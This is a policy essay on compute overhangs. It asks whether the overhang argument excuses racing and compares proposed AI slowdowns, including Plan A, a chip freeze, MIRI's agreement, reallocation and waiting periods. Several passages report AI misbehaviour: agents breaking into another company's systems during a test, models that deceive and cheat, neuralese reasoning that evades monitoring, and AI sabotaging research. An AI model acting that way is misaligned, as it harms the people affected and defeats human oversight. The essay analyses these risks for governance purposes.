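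Another comment on the essay assigned numbers to humanity's chance of survival in two possible worlds. If takeoff is naturally fast and alignment is very hard, acceleration reduces the chance from 1% to 0%. If overhangs strongly affect progress and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration raises it from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

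Almost all of that advantage comes from the jump from 5% to 50%. In our numerical example, the best form of acceleration lengthens a 12-month takeoff by 5 to 7 months. The extra time could matter a lot, but it seems too little to make survival ten times as likely, especially when takeoff also starts a year earlier.

Critics reply that if takeoff comes earlier, less safety research will have been done. At the rate of learning in Gan's scenario, a takeoff one year earlier would make each hazard 2.8 times as large, assuming all of the lost research would have applied to later models. Supporters can answer that researchers would have learned little during part of that year without stronger models to study.

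We can compare the two effects by reversing the earlier calculation for a delay. Suppose developers bring takeoff forward by a year using existing chips, while the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. The danger from moving to new capability levels falls only if the share of the lost safety research that would have applied to later models is below a threshold. That threshold ranges from 22% to 62%, depending on the research elasticity and how steeply danger rises with speed. It would be somewhat higher if we also counted the research people could do in the extra months of takeoff.

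Someone who shares Belrose's low opinion of research without frontier models could reasonably put the useful share below that threshold. But this argument justifies acceleration only if it makes takeoff slower. If acceleration comes from building more chips, takeoff is at least as fast as before, and losing any useful safety research makes it more dangerous.

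## Check whether the argument is serving as an excuse to race

AI companies can profit from going faster whether or not doing so slows takeoff, so critics suspect that some people in the industry use the overhang argument as an excuse to race. They complain that people treat an overhang as decisive without showing that it outweighs the benefit of a delay. They also accuse OpenAI of warning about spare compute and then trying to build as much compute as it could.

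### Who has to prove what

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who bring up overhangs often leave it unclear whether they think a pause would do harm or just help less. Others turn out to object that campaigning for a pause brings bad publicity or takes effort away from something better, and those objections need their own evidence.

According to the post, the claim that a pause does harm usually rests on two beliefs. One is that researchers will learn most of what they need from models close to superhuman level. The other is that capabilities rebound so fast after a pause that researchers know less when AI reaches a given level than they would have without the pause. The post mainly disputes that capabilities would rebound that fast.

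Its example compares a smooth path, where models gain one capability point at each of ten steps, with a pause that holds them at zero for nine steps before they gain all ten points in the last. The smooth path looks better because researchers spend much longer with each generation of models. But this assumes that the danger starts at ten points, rather than at seven or two, and that developers would gain all ten points at once. We can change either assumption and work out when AI becomes dangerous. In the last column, developers gain only five points in the first step after the pause and then return to one point per step.

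| Points at which AI becomes dangerous | Step reached with smooth progress | Step reached after a pause and full rebound | Step reached after a pause and half a rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.7 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The pause delays the danger by between 2.7 and 7.4 steps in every case but one. It gains no time if the rebound is complete and the danger starts exactly where the rebound ends. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker models.

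The post calls the delay a first-order effect of a pause and the overhang a second-order effect, since the overhang only exists because of the delay. Second-order effects are sometimes larger, but the post advises presuming that they aren't until somebody has looked at the details. The earlier estimates partly support this, since a two-year pause added more time before takeoff than it removed during takeoff. But if compute grows fast and danger rises steeply with takeoff speed, safety research can't keep up with the overhang. Overturning the presumption therefore requires committing to assumptions like these.

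Two of the post's reasons for expecting a slow rebound seem weaker to us. The first is the chip shortage of 2023, which the post treats as very strong evidence against a sharp jump. In a shortage, developers would use more chips if they could buy them, and a pause during which factories kept running could end the shortage. The second is that researchers would lose much time, compared with a takeoff of about two years, only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, which the post describes as unlikely. In our earlier invented example, a developer released a much larger model nine months after the limits ended, which is within that range.

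The post's more convincing argument is that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything developers need, including chips, research, engineering tools and new staff. Something would probably still be scarce when the pause ended.

People who want a pause also need to specify what it would forbid, because the size of the overhang depends on that. If they say only that everyone should stop until safety catches up, nobody can estimate it. One critic of the overhang argument on LessWrong admitted that supporters of a vaguely defined pause tend to avoid the subject. The critic thought this was why the argument sounds so decisive, since its proponents have numbers that can't be tested without a specific proposal. With a draft policy, people could check for an overhang when designing the pause.

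The same discussion shows that a specific version of the argument can depend on so many assumptions that it is unlikely overall, even if each one sounds plausible. One participant imagined governments pausing AI only after it had put huge numbers of people out of work. By then AI might be close to automating AI research, and a small improvement in algorithms could make the pause impossible to enforce. The critic replied that the pause would also have to last long enough for a large stock of chips to build up, but end before safety researchers had achieved much. The participant thought the assumptions about unemployment and automation were fairly likely, but was much less confident about the two timing assumptions. If the first two each have an 80% chance, the timing assumptions each have a 30% chance, and all four are independent, the whole story has about a 6% chance. These odds are invented,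 and other stories also lead to a dangerous overhang.

### OpenAI's search for more chips

Sam Altman has been accused of inconsistency. In February 2023 he favoured reaching AGI early, partly because there would be less spare compute then. After OpenAI's board briefly fired him that November, reports appeared that he had been seeking money in the Middle East for a chip venture. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips.

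In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced another plan, Stargate, to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. That September and October, OpenAI announced plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for chips that would draw about 26 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of 26 large nuclear reactors. OpenAI's actual compute had also been growing faster than the world's total.

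If Anyone Builds It calls the overhang argument Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead, and says his rush to build more hardware showed that the argument was hollow. It treats the episode as an example of how executives seize on any argument that might justify racing. It advises readers to judge such arguments on their merits, without giving them extra weight because the head of an AI company made them.

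The chip plans conflict with the reasoning of 2023. People online disagreed about whether more chips would make takeoff faster, and in our earlier comparison the answer depended on what was limiting takeoff. But building more chips didn't slow takeoff in either case, and a slower takeoff was the benefit Altman had given as a reason for hurrying.

Altman's defenders could reply that chips a company uses immediately aren't idle, so they don't leave room for a sudden, much larger training run. That is a fair point about training, but the same chips can still speed up takeoff later. They could also argue that a bigger lead would give OpenAI more control at the critical moment. This works only if OpenAI keeps the chips for itself, because new factories that sold to everyone would help its rivals too.

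Altman may also think AI's benefits for people alive today justify the risk of going fast. This would explain both the statement and the chip plans without any bad motive, but it would mean the overhang was not his main reason for hurrying. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

A bad motive wouldn't make the argument false. Muehlhauser and Bostrom described the danger of accumulated hardware in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Forethought, which sells no AI models, makes one of the strongest versions of the argument against Plan A, and the AI Futures Project takes the argument seriously even though it wants a slowdown. OpenAI's inconsistency matters because the company knows more than outsiders about how quickly it could use spare chips. If it had turned down chips it could afford because it feared an overhang, that would have been evidence of a real danger. Since it made no such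 sacrifice, its endorsement is very weak evidence.

### What Altman says now

Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly called for an industry slowdown in early September 2026. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human.

When Amodei called for pacing later that month, Altman agreed within a day. In his reply, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also promised to match Anthropic's offer of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

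In posts two days later, quoted in Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". He accepted that progress would be slower than it could be, but said this would be well worth it. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that a model will stay under control, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that the company must be willing to pause or slow down if it can't make a convincing case. OpenAI had already stopped training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

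Altman went further on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Altman added in a post that day that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

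Overhangs don't come up in Altman's reply to Amodei or in the passages that Kanchwala and Landymore quote. We know of no statement in which Altman has withdrawn his 2023 argument or explained why it no longer applies.

By Altman's earlier reasoning, an overhang should worry him more now, because the world has far more AI compute than it had in 2023. A limit on capability would also hold back frontier models while developers kept buying chips. Raising the limit gradually would reduce the danger, as in the earlier example of a rising ceiling on training runs. But Altman now needs to explain how his own proposal answers the objection he once raised.

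Amodei does explain why his view of slowing down changed. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Altman could give the same explanation, and then opposing a delay in 2023 and supporting one now would not be suspicious. But this explanation covers only how useful the extra time would be, not what would happen to the chips that accumulate in the meantime.

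### Slowing down can be convenient too

If we distrust an argument for speed because it suits AI companies, we should ask whether slowing down suits them too. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that it does. He believes the concern for safety behind Amodei's proposal is real, but says pacing would also solve several business problems for the leading laboratories. Three months earlier, he made a similar argument about Anthropic, writing that its sincere belief in safety gave it licence to pursue its commercial goals aggressively.

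Thompson calls these business problems overhangs, but he uses the word in a different sense. The first he discusses is a "capability overhang", which usually means that models can do more than people have learned to use them for. His overhangs have formed because models are improving so rapidly, and a pause could shrink them while increasing the kind in the argument against a slowdown, which grows when progress slows. His title is therefore not evidence that a slowdown would reduce the risk of a jump.

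Thompson also thinks AI agents are so useful, and use so much computing, that the world needs all the data centres companies are building. If he is right, customers would keep paying for new chips even if models stopped improving for a while. That would weaken the reply that a pause would quickly reduce investment in hardware, and so strengthen the case that an overhang would build up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is harsher about Amodei's plan. He also accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine, but argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He is especially doubtful about placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them. Evaluators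 without that backing might depend on the industry for their pay, or hope for a job at the company they are checking.

A further reason for suspicion is that an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly is also an agreement to compete less. Amodei wants an exemption from American competition law so that companies can coordinate. Altman has said that OpenAI won't wait for one before acting, which makes his support for pacing look a little less self-serving.

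Costly actions are better evidence than statements. According to Landymore, Anthropic is delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and this period could grow. These steps probably cost the company money, but they are small. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about 11% in six weeks, enough to make research 5% to 8% faster. An overhang that small is not a serious reason to object to the delay.

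If Anthropic held back its models for longer, say two years, while still buying far more compute as planned, it would build up the kind of stock that the overhang argument warns about, even if customers used the chips in the meantime. Both supporters and opponents of pacing can misjudge an overhang to suit their case, supporters by ignoring it and opponents by exaggerating it.

### Questions that expose an excuse

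Someone who uses the overhang as an excuse has no need to know how big it is. Someone who really worries about it should care about the size, and should favour anything that makes it smaller, even when this is bad for business. We can test for that with five questions:

- Does the speaker also oppose adding chips?
- Does the speaker give a size for the overhang and say how fast developers could use it?
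- Does the speaker weigh the danger of a jump against what people could do with the delay?
- Would the speaker accept a slowdown that left little overhang?
- Does the speaker still mention the overhang when proposing a slowdown of their own?

An honest person can fail some of these checks, for example by never having tried to estimate the overhang, and a well-prepared lobbyist could pass most of them. The questions about chips and about accepting a better-designed slowdown are the hardest to fake, because the answers can cost an AI company money.

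The next table applies them to Altman's statement of February 2023, together with what he has said and done since.

| Question | Altman's answer |
|---|---|
| Opposes adding chips? | No. Within a year he was looking for investors to build far more of them. |
| Gives a size and speed? | No. The statement has no figures and doesn't define the term. |
| Weighs the jump against the delay? | Only one side. It explains why a slow takeoff is valuable, but not what people might achieve in the years before a later one. |
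| Would accept a slowdown that left little overhang? | Possibly. It foresaw limits on the growth of compute used for new models, though not on the supply of chips. |
| Mentions it when proposing a slowdown? | Not in his reply to Amodei or in the quoted parts of his later posts. |

The answer about chips is the strongest evidence against the statement. Altman could have acted directly on his concern but did the opposite, so we think the overhang probably had little influence on how fast OpenAI chose to go. His openness to limits on compute counts in his favour, since a company that only wanted an excuse to race would have had little reason to suggest them.

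## Choose a slowdown that limits the overhang

Someone who takes overhangs seriously and still wants to slow AI down has to choose a slowdown that leaves little overhang. AI Impacts notes that a jump requires both a sudden end to the slowdown, or a breach of it, and a quick catch-up. A designer can therefore keep the stock of unused chips and methods small, or control how quickly anyone can use it afterwards. The main proposals differ widely in how much they do either, and they fail in different ways.

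### Plan A: hold back software and build more chips

Plan A, the US-China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, would leave by far the largest stock of chips. It would hold back software progress from about 2030 and let models improve mainly through larger training runs. Compute would grow about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that.

The plan's designers want the extra compute partly so that developers can use safer methods that need more of it. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, so people can check their reasoning for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in internal numbers, called neuralese, might be more efficient but would be much harder to monitor. If both countries ban neuralese, they will need more compute to reach the same capability. Suppose, for illustration, that readable reasoning takes ten times as much compute. If compute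 grows fivefold each year, new chips will provide that tenfold increase in about 17 months.

Chips are also easier to guard than ideas, because a covert project can copy a better algorithm but not a larger data centre. If most progress comes from chips, the two countries can publish their methods and let outsiders check the laboratories' work without helping a cheat much. The drawback is that inspectors must track more chips. To rule out a hidden project with 500,000 chips, they must account for 99.5% of a supply of 100 million, but 99.95% of a supply of a billion.

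One of Plan A's designers argues that the amount of relevant safety research matters more than the length of the slowdown. If models keep improving, researchers have better systems to study and better AI assistants. The designer puts the chance of a great future at 95% if a ten-year Plan A goes as written, 50% under a ten-year slowdown with harsh compute caps and no exceptions for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown.

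The 95% figure assumes the deal holds. If half of such deals broke down, and a breakdown left the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the average would be about 58%. If a breakdown left no chance, the average would be about 48%. So by the designer's numbers, Plan A beats doing nothing even if half of all attempts break down and leave no chance. Its advantage over a cruder slowdown, however, depends on the deal holding or on somebody removing the chips if it fails.

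### The safeguard that Plan A depends on

The designers would address this by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres as it left, because it couldn't defend them and wouldn't want its rival to capture them. Both countries would then fall back on a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", split between them in roughly the same proportions as compute was before the deal.

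The designers chose places close to the rival because, if the data centres were further away, the two countries might fight over them, one might capture and hold them, or neither might bother to destroy them.

Almost all of the compute would have to be destroyed to prevent a faster takeoff after a breakdown. By 2033, compute under the plan has grown about 100-fold. If a tenth of it survived, there would still be ten times as much as before the deal, enough to make takeoff three to five times faster. By 2040, compute has grown about 10,000-fold, and takeoff would be 10 to 25 times faster even if 99% of it were destroyed.

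Forethought doubts that a violator's data centres would be shut down quickly enough. A takeoff that starts in 2033 with all the accumulated chips might last two weeks, so spending three days confirming a violation would use up about a fifth of it. The country that broke the deal could also copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. It might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance, or have troops ready to defend the sites. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its data centres to make them harder to defend.

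The greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy the chips. If the United States broke the deal, destroying the chips on both sides would cost both economies a great deal. It would also leave China further behind, because under the plan China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in cold storage. China would carry out the threat only if its leaders still believed that a fast takeoff could end in disaster for everyone.

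Carrying out the threat would also become more destructive over time. A country that kept its chip factories could soon replace its data centres, and one that kept its robots could soon replace the factories. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots within the rival's reach too, and by the late 2030s they make up most of the physical economy. Forethought's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck most of two economies. It would also require people to trust AI systems with weapons during a slowdown meant to establish whether such systems can be trusted.

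We think the safeguard is credible in the early years, when a government would be giving up some new buildings, and much less credible by 2040. Plan A would be easier to defend if it let compute grow only as fast as both sides could show they were able and willing to destroy it.

### Freeze the chips and let software advance slowly

Forethought proposes the reverse, in which governments would ban the construction of new compute and chip factories while developers slowly made models more capable through better software. There would be no stock of new chips to release. Even if the ban ended overnight and every idle factory immediately returned to its present output, the world's compute would take a year to grow 1.9-fold, which would make research 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

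Software progress would probably slow too, if Whitfill and colleagues are right that it depends on growing compute. But their model leaves out a software-driven intelligence explosion, so we can't use it to judge whether a chip freeze would hold back AI that was already close to improving itself. Regulators would need separate limits on software to hold back such AI.

Forethought's main argument for starting this way is that it keeps more options open. Nobody knows yet whether the safeguard in Plan A would work, or whether inspectors could find every covert project. If governments freeze chips first and then find they can't make neuralese models safe, they can allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If they build the chips first and then find the safeguard doesn't work, they have to destroy data centres and factories that people have come to depend on.

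This argument seems right about chips, but it leaves out that advances in software are harder to undo than advances in hardware, because a government that can scrap a data centre still can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Software advances also apply to every chip in the world, including hidden ones.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that one of the main difficulties for any slowdown is that governments find it harder to monitor research on algorithms than access to compute, so any compute outside their control becomes more powerful as algorithms improve. Suppose the world's supply of chips is frozen, a covert project has half a percent of it, and every new method leaks to the project. If methods improve threefold a year, the project needs a little under five years to have as much effective compute as the whole world had at the start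 of the freeze, or about 11 years if they improve 1.6-fold a year.

Forethought accepts that leaks are a serious drawback and suggests that laboratories could reduce them by improving their security and favouring algorithms that work well only on large clusters. Laboratories could also design software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on a covert project's machines. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from some important methods grow with scale, which suggests that favouring large-cluster algorithms could help. However, a government would have to persuade laboratories to avoid cheap methods that work everywhere.

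The other drawback is that models would become harder to read. With a fixed supply of chips, developers would be under pressure to replace large models that reason in plain language with smaller ones that use neuralese. In the earlier example, readable reasoning needs ten times the compute. Better methods would take about two years to make up that difference, and developers could have used those gains to make models more capable instead. Forethought replies that people will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually. Under Plan A they would do so later, with help from more capable AI, but there would be far more chips by then.

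Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but currently leans towards starting with software. Freezing chips is clearly better for limiting an overhang. Whether it is better overall depends mostly on how much of the new software would leak, and on whether people could slow software progress at all once they stopped using the chip supply to do it.

### Restrict both chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI's technical governance team, would restrict both. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The leading Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train in 2025, so even a run of that size would be banned. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition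 would make exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group below that limit could do little damage with today's methods. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could get the same result in less than two months.

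That is why the MIRI team would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Besides steady yearly gains, it worries about sudden ones and about kinds of AI that need far less compute. By one estimate, the Transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. To enforce the ban, governments would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. The team thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

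If the research ban works, the agreement leaves almost no stock of new methods, but it still lets chips accumulate. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory, but it wouldn't stop production. Customer demand could keep the supply growing throughout a halt that might last decades. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be about 16 times as much after three years.

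The MIRI team acknowledges that a country that abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence quickly with the chips it already had, leaving others little time to stop it. If a million H100s could all work on one training run at half their peak speed, they could complete 10^27 operations, a thousand times the legal limit, in a little over three weeks. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The team chose to leave the chips in place because people could keep using today's AI, which makes the agreement easier to accept, and because it expects strong inspections and enforcement to be enough.

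That choice looks reasonable for a short halt but weaker for one lasting decades. Adding a ban on new chips would greatly reduce the overhang without taking away anyone's existing AI services. It would also bring the agreement closer to Forethought's proposal, except that the agreement would also halt software progress. One of Plan A's designers objects to going further and dismantling the industry, because a covert project with 100,000 chips could then give a country a real advantage, whereas it would have little effect in a world full of legal data centres.

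The agreement also has no fixed end date. The MIRI team suggests lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have spent years solving problems successfully, and then letting a single monitored project proceed carefully. That would release the chips gradually, while a collapse of the agreement would release them all at once. The team says world leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a covert project and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

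Which countries participate also matters. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety

Companies could begin a smaller slowdown without a treaty. Besides the public reports on compute use, Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies move much of their compute out of capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, raises serving customers from 19% to 51%, and gives more to safety research and detecting misuse. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about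 a year. They doubt a year would be enough, so they want governments to use it to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A or a halt of the kind MIRI proposes.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks. If companies started doing that research, the government would reward them for moving compute and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or to other useful goals.

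Reallocation leaves hardly any chips idle, but it doesn't remove the overhang, because a company can move the chips back. Raising capabilities research's share of compute from 15% to 66% would give it 4.4 times as much compute and make it two to three times faster. We estimated earlier that chips for coding agents could probably move within days, and chips for a large training run within weeks or months. The company would also have to break promises to customers who had come to rely on the extra capacity, and this might delay the move more than the engineering would.

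The effect is smaller when measured against no slowdown, because a year's growth in the chip supply makes research only 1.6 to 1.9 times faster. That overhang is modest for a year's delay, but it would grow if governments kept renewing the cap instead of using the time to agree on something better.

Outsiders would notice a large switch fairly soon. On the proposal's website, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a report every two weeks and that independent auditors check it. A company that returned to its old share just after a report could work undetected for about two weeks and gain as much extra progress as it would make in two to four weeks at the capped speed.

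Slow cheating is harder to catch. A company could classify capabilities research as something else, or use unreported chips. Larsen and Dean propose that each report describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, from outside capabilities research. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. Its research would then go about 20% to 25% faster than the cap allows.

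The rules could also get tighter or looser as people learn more. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development, a tax that rises as the company approaches that cap, and a separate cap on single training runs in case someone evades the others. The essay favours rising caps over a complete pause, because nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable, and a pause that starts and ends too early may leave no more time for the critical period, or perhaps even less. A cap that rises on a schedule also limits the jump, like the rising ceiling on training runs in the earlier example.

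### Go no faster after the restart

Gan's learn-then-replay policy takes this idea furthest. A laboratory stops capabilities research for up to a year and spends all its compute on safety. It then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, at the same speed, so it reaches each capability level up to a year late.

The policy uses the growth in compute that normally makes an overhang dangerous. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so the original path takes an eighth of the laboratory's compute instead of half, and the other seven eighths go to safety research until takeoff ends. The result doesn't depend on such fast growth. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the original path would take a fifth of it, and by Gan's formula safety research during the replay would be only about 3% slower than with fourfold growth.

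Gan designed the policy so that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling of about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no capability level arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. Without any safety research, the hazard from just running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling for all three companies together, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With every chip devoted to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the scenario's rate of learning, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

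The 18-month takeoff and the 12-month delay give the laboratory 30 months, which leaves some time for research to go worse than expected. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Learn-then-replay can keep them down to 69%. At that level the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. This comparison understates the policy's benefit, because the main scenario assumes more productive safety research, and full speed would be even more dangerous at 69%.

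This leaves customers without AI services for 30 months. They lose all the value of those services over the first two years but only 13% over five, because most of the value comes later, when compute has grown and the models are much better. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss has a learning period of only 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

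An AI company probably couldn't survive 30 months without revenue unless a government funded it. Gan also considers a version that keeps safety research at its usual 5% of compute during the replay and gives customers more than 80%. That would be far easier to finance, but it keeps the promises only if safety research is 8% more productive than the scenario assumes.

The policy also depends on early research staying useful. If half of the knowledge stops applying as models improve, a year of learning isn't enough even at the assumed productivity. Gan's model also assumes that the laboratory follows the rule, and it leaves out how a rival would react. The laboratory has the chips for a faster takeoff the whole time, so if it abandoned the rule during the replay and returned to using half of its compute for capabilities, its research would go 2 to 2.6 times faster.

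A regulator could enforce the replay with the reports that Larsen and Dean propose. Their 15% cap is already close to Gan's 12.5%. At each date, the regulator would limit the company's compute for capabilities research to what the company would have used a year earlier. The limit would keep rising, so the company could make progress, but never in a burst.

### Amodei's waiting periods and Carlsmith's brakes

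The developers' own proposals are milder. In September Amodei called for independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles. Three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two are a speed limit on AI that improves itself and pacing the frontier more generally. The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

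In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its experimental 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the first milestone would be delayed by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

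Lifland would prefer a cap on research compute, or a longer wait. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had suggested a wait of about nine months, which would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals.

A waiting period leaves little overhang. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by about half during a five-month delay, enough to make research 20% to 30% faster. The company would also have one or more newer models it could start using immediately if the rule were lifted. With a nine-month wait, those models could be much better than the ones it had been using, so governments should shorten a long wait in steps instead of ending it all at once.

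Amodei doesn't use the overhang to argue against a longer slowdown. In November he rejected stopping or pausing AI because authoritarian states might build it first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. The two reasons he gave in September for slowing down were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. None of these reasons involves spare chips. He wants to keep American export controls, which limit China's supply of compute, but a waiting period wouldn't limit America's supply.

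Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, lists overhangs among the ways that restraint could do more harm than good, because built-up progress might reach a society that hasn't adapted to it. He worries more that an international slowdown could concentrate power, and that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments.

Carlsmith still argues for "building the brakes", so that governments can slow down if the evidence gets worse. He also distinguishes halting progress from deciding which further steps are safe. The second is harder, because countries might have to share secret algorithms to judge each other's models. Governments could postpone that decision, but they would need to make it quickly if the halt failed. It matters most for an overhang, since whoever approves the next step also decides how fast companies use the chips that have accumulated.

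### Matching the design to the length of the slowdown

For a delay of a year or so, moving compute away from capabilities research seems best. It needs no new treaty and leaves a modest overhang, and a cap that rises on a schedule can control the restart. For a delay of several years, the growth of the chip supply matters most in these designs, so governments should limit it early, while there is less to give up. Plan A makes sense mainly for people who are confident in its safeguard or think software would leak badly under a chip freeze.

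The table compares the designs. Each speed is how fast research could go if the limits disappeared and companies returned to their old priorities, relative to research at the same capability level without a slowdown.

| Design | What it leaves unused | How it is meant to end | Research speed after a sudden end | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A very large stock of chips, and banned methods that everyone can read | Both countries approve further steps, and superintelligence follows around 2040 | 10 to 25 times faster after three years | The deal breaks down and nobody destroys the chips |
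| Forethought's chip freeze | Idle factories and few chips | Governments allow more chips if software alone proves too risky | No faster at first, because new chips take time to make | Methods leak to covert projects, or software speeds up by itself |
| MIRI's agreement | Chips that serve customers, and few new methods | Governments lift the limits after years of success in alignment research | Up to 4 to 7 times faster after three years | A country leaves openly and uses its existing chips |
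| Larsen and Dean's reallocation | No idle chips, but many that companies could move back | A more durable policy replaces it after about a year | 1.6 to 1.9 times faster after a one-year delay | Companies switch back, or mislabel their research |
| Gan's learn-then-replay | Chips reserved for safety research | The laboratory repeats its original path a year late | 2 to 2.6 times faster during the replay | The laboratory runs out of money or patience, or early research stops applying |
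| Amodei's waiting period | The newest models, for two or three months | A government agency changes the length of the wait | 1.2 to 1.3 times faster after a five-month delay | The delay is too short to make much difference |
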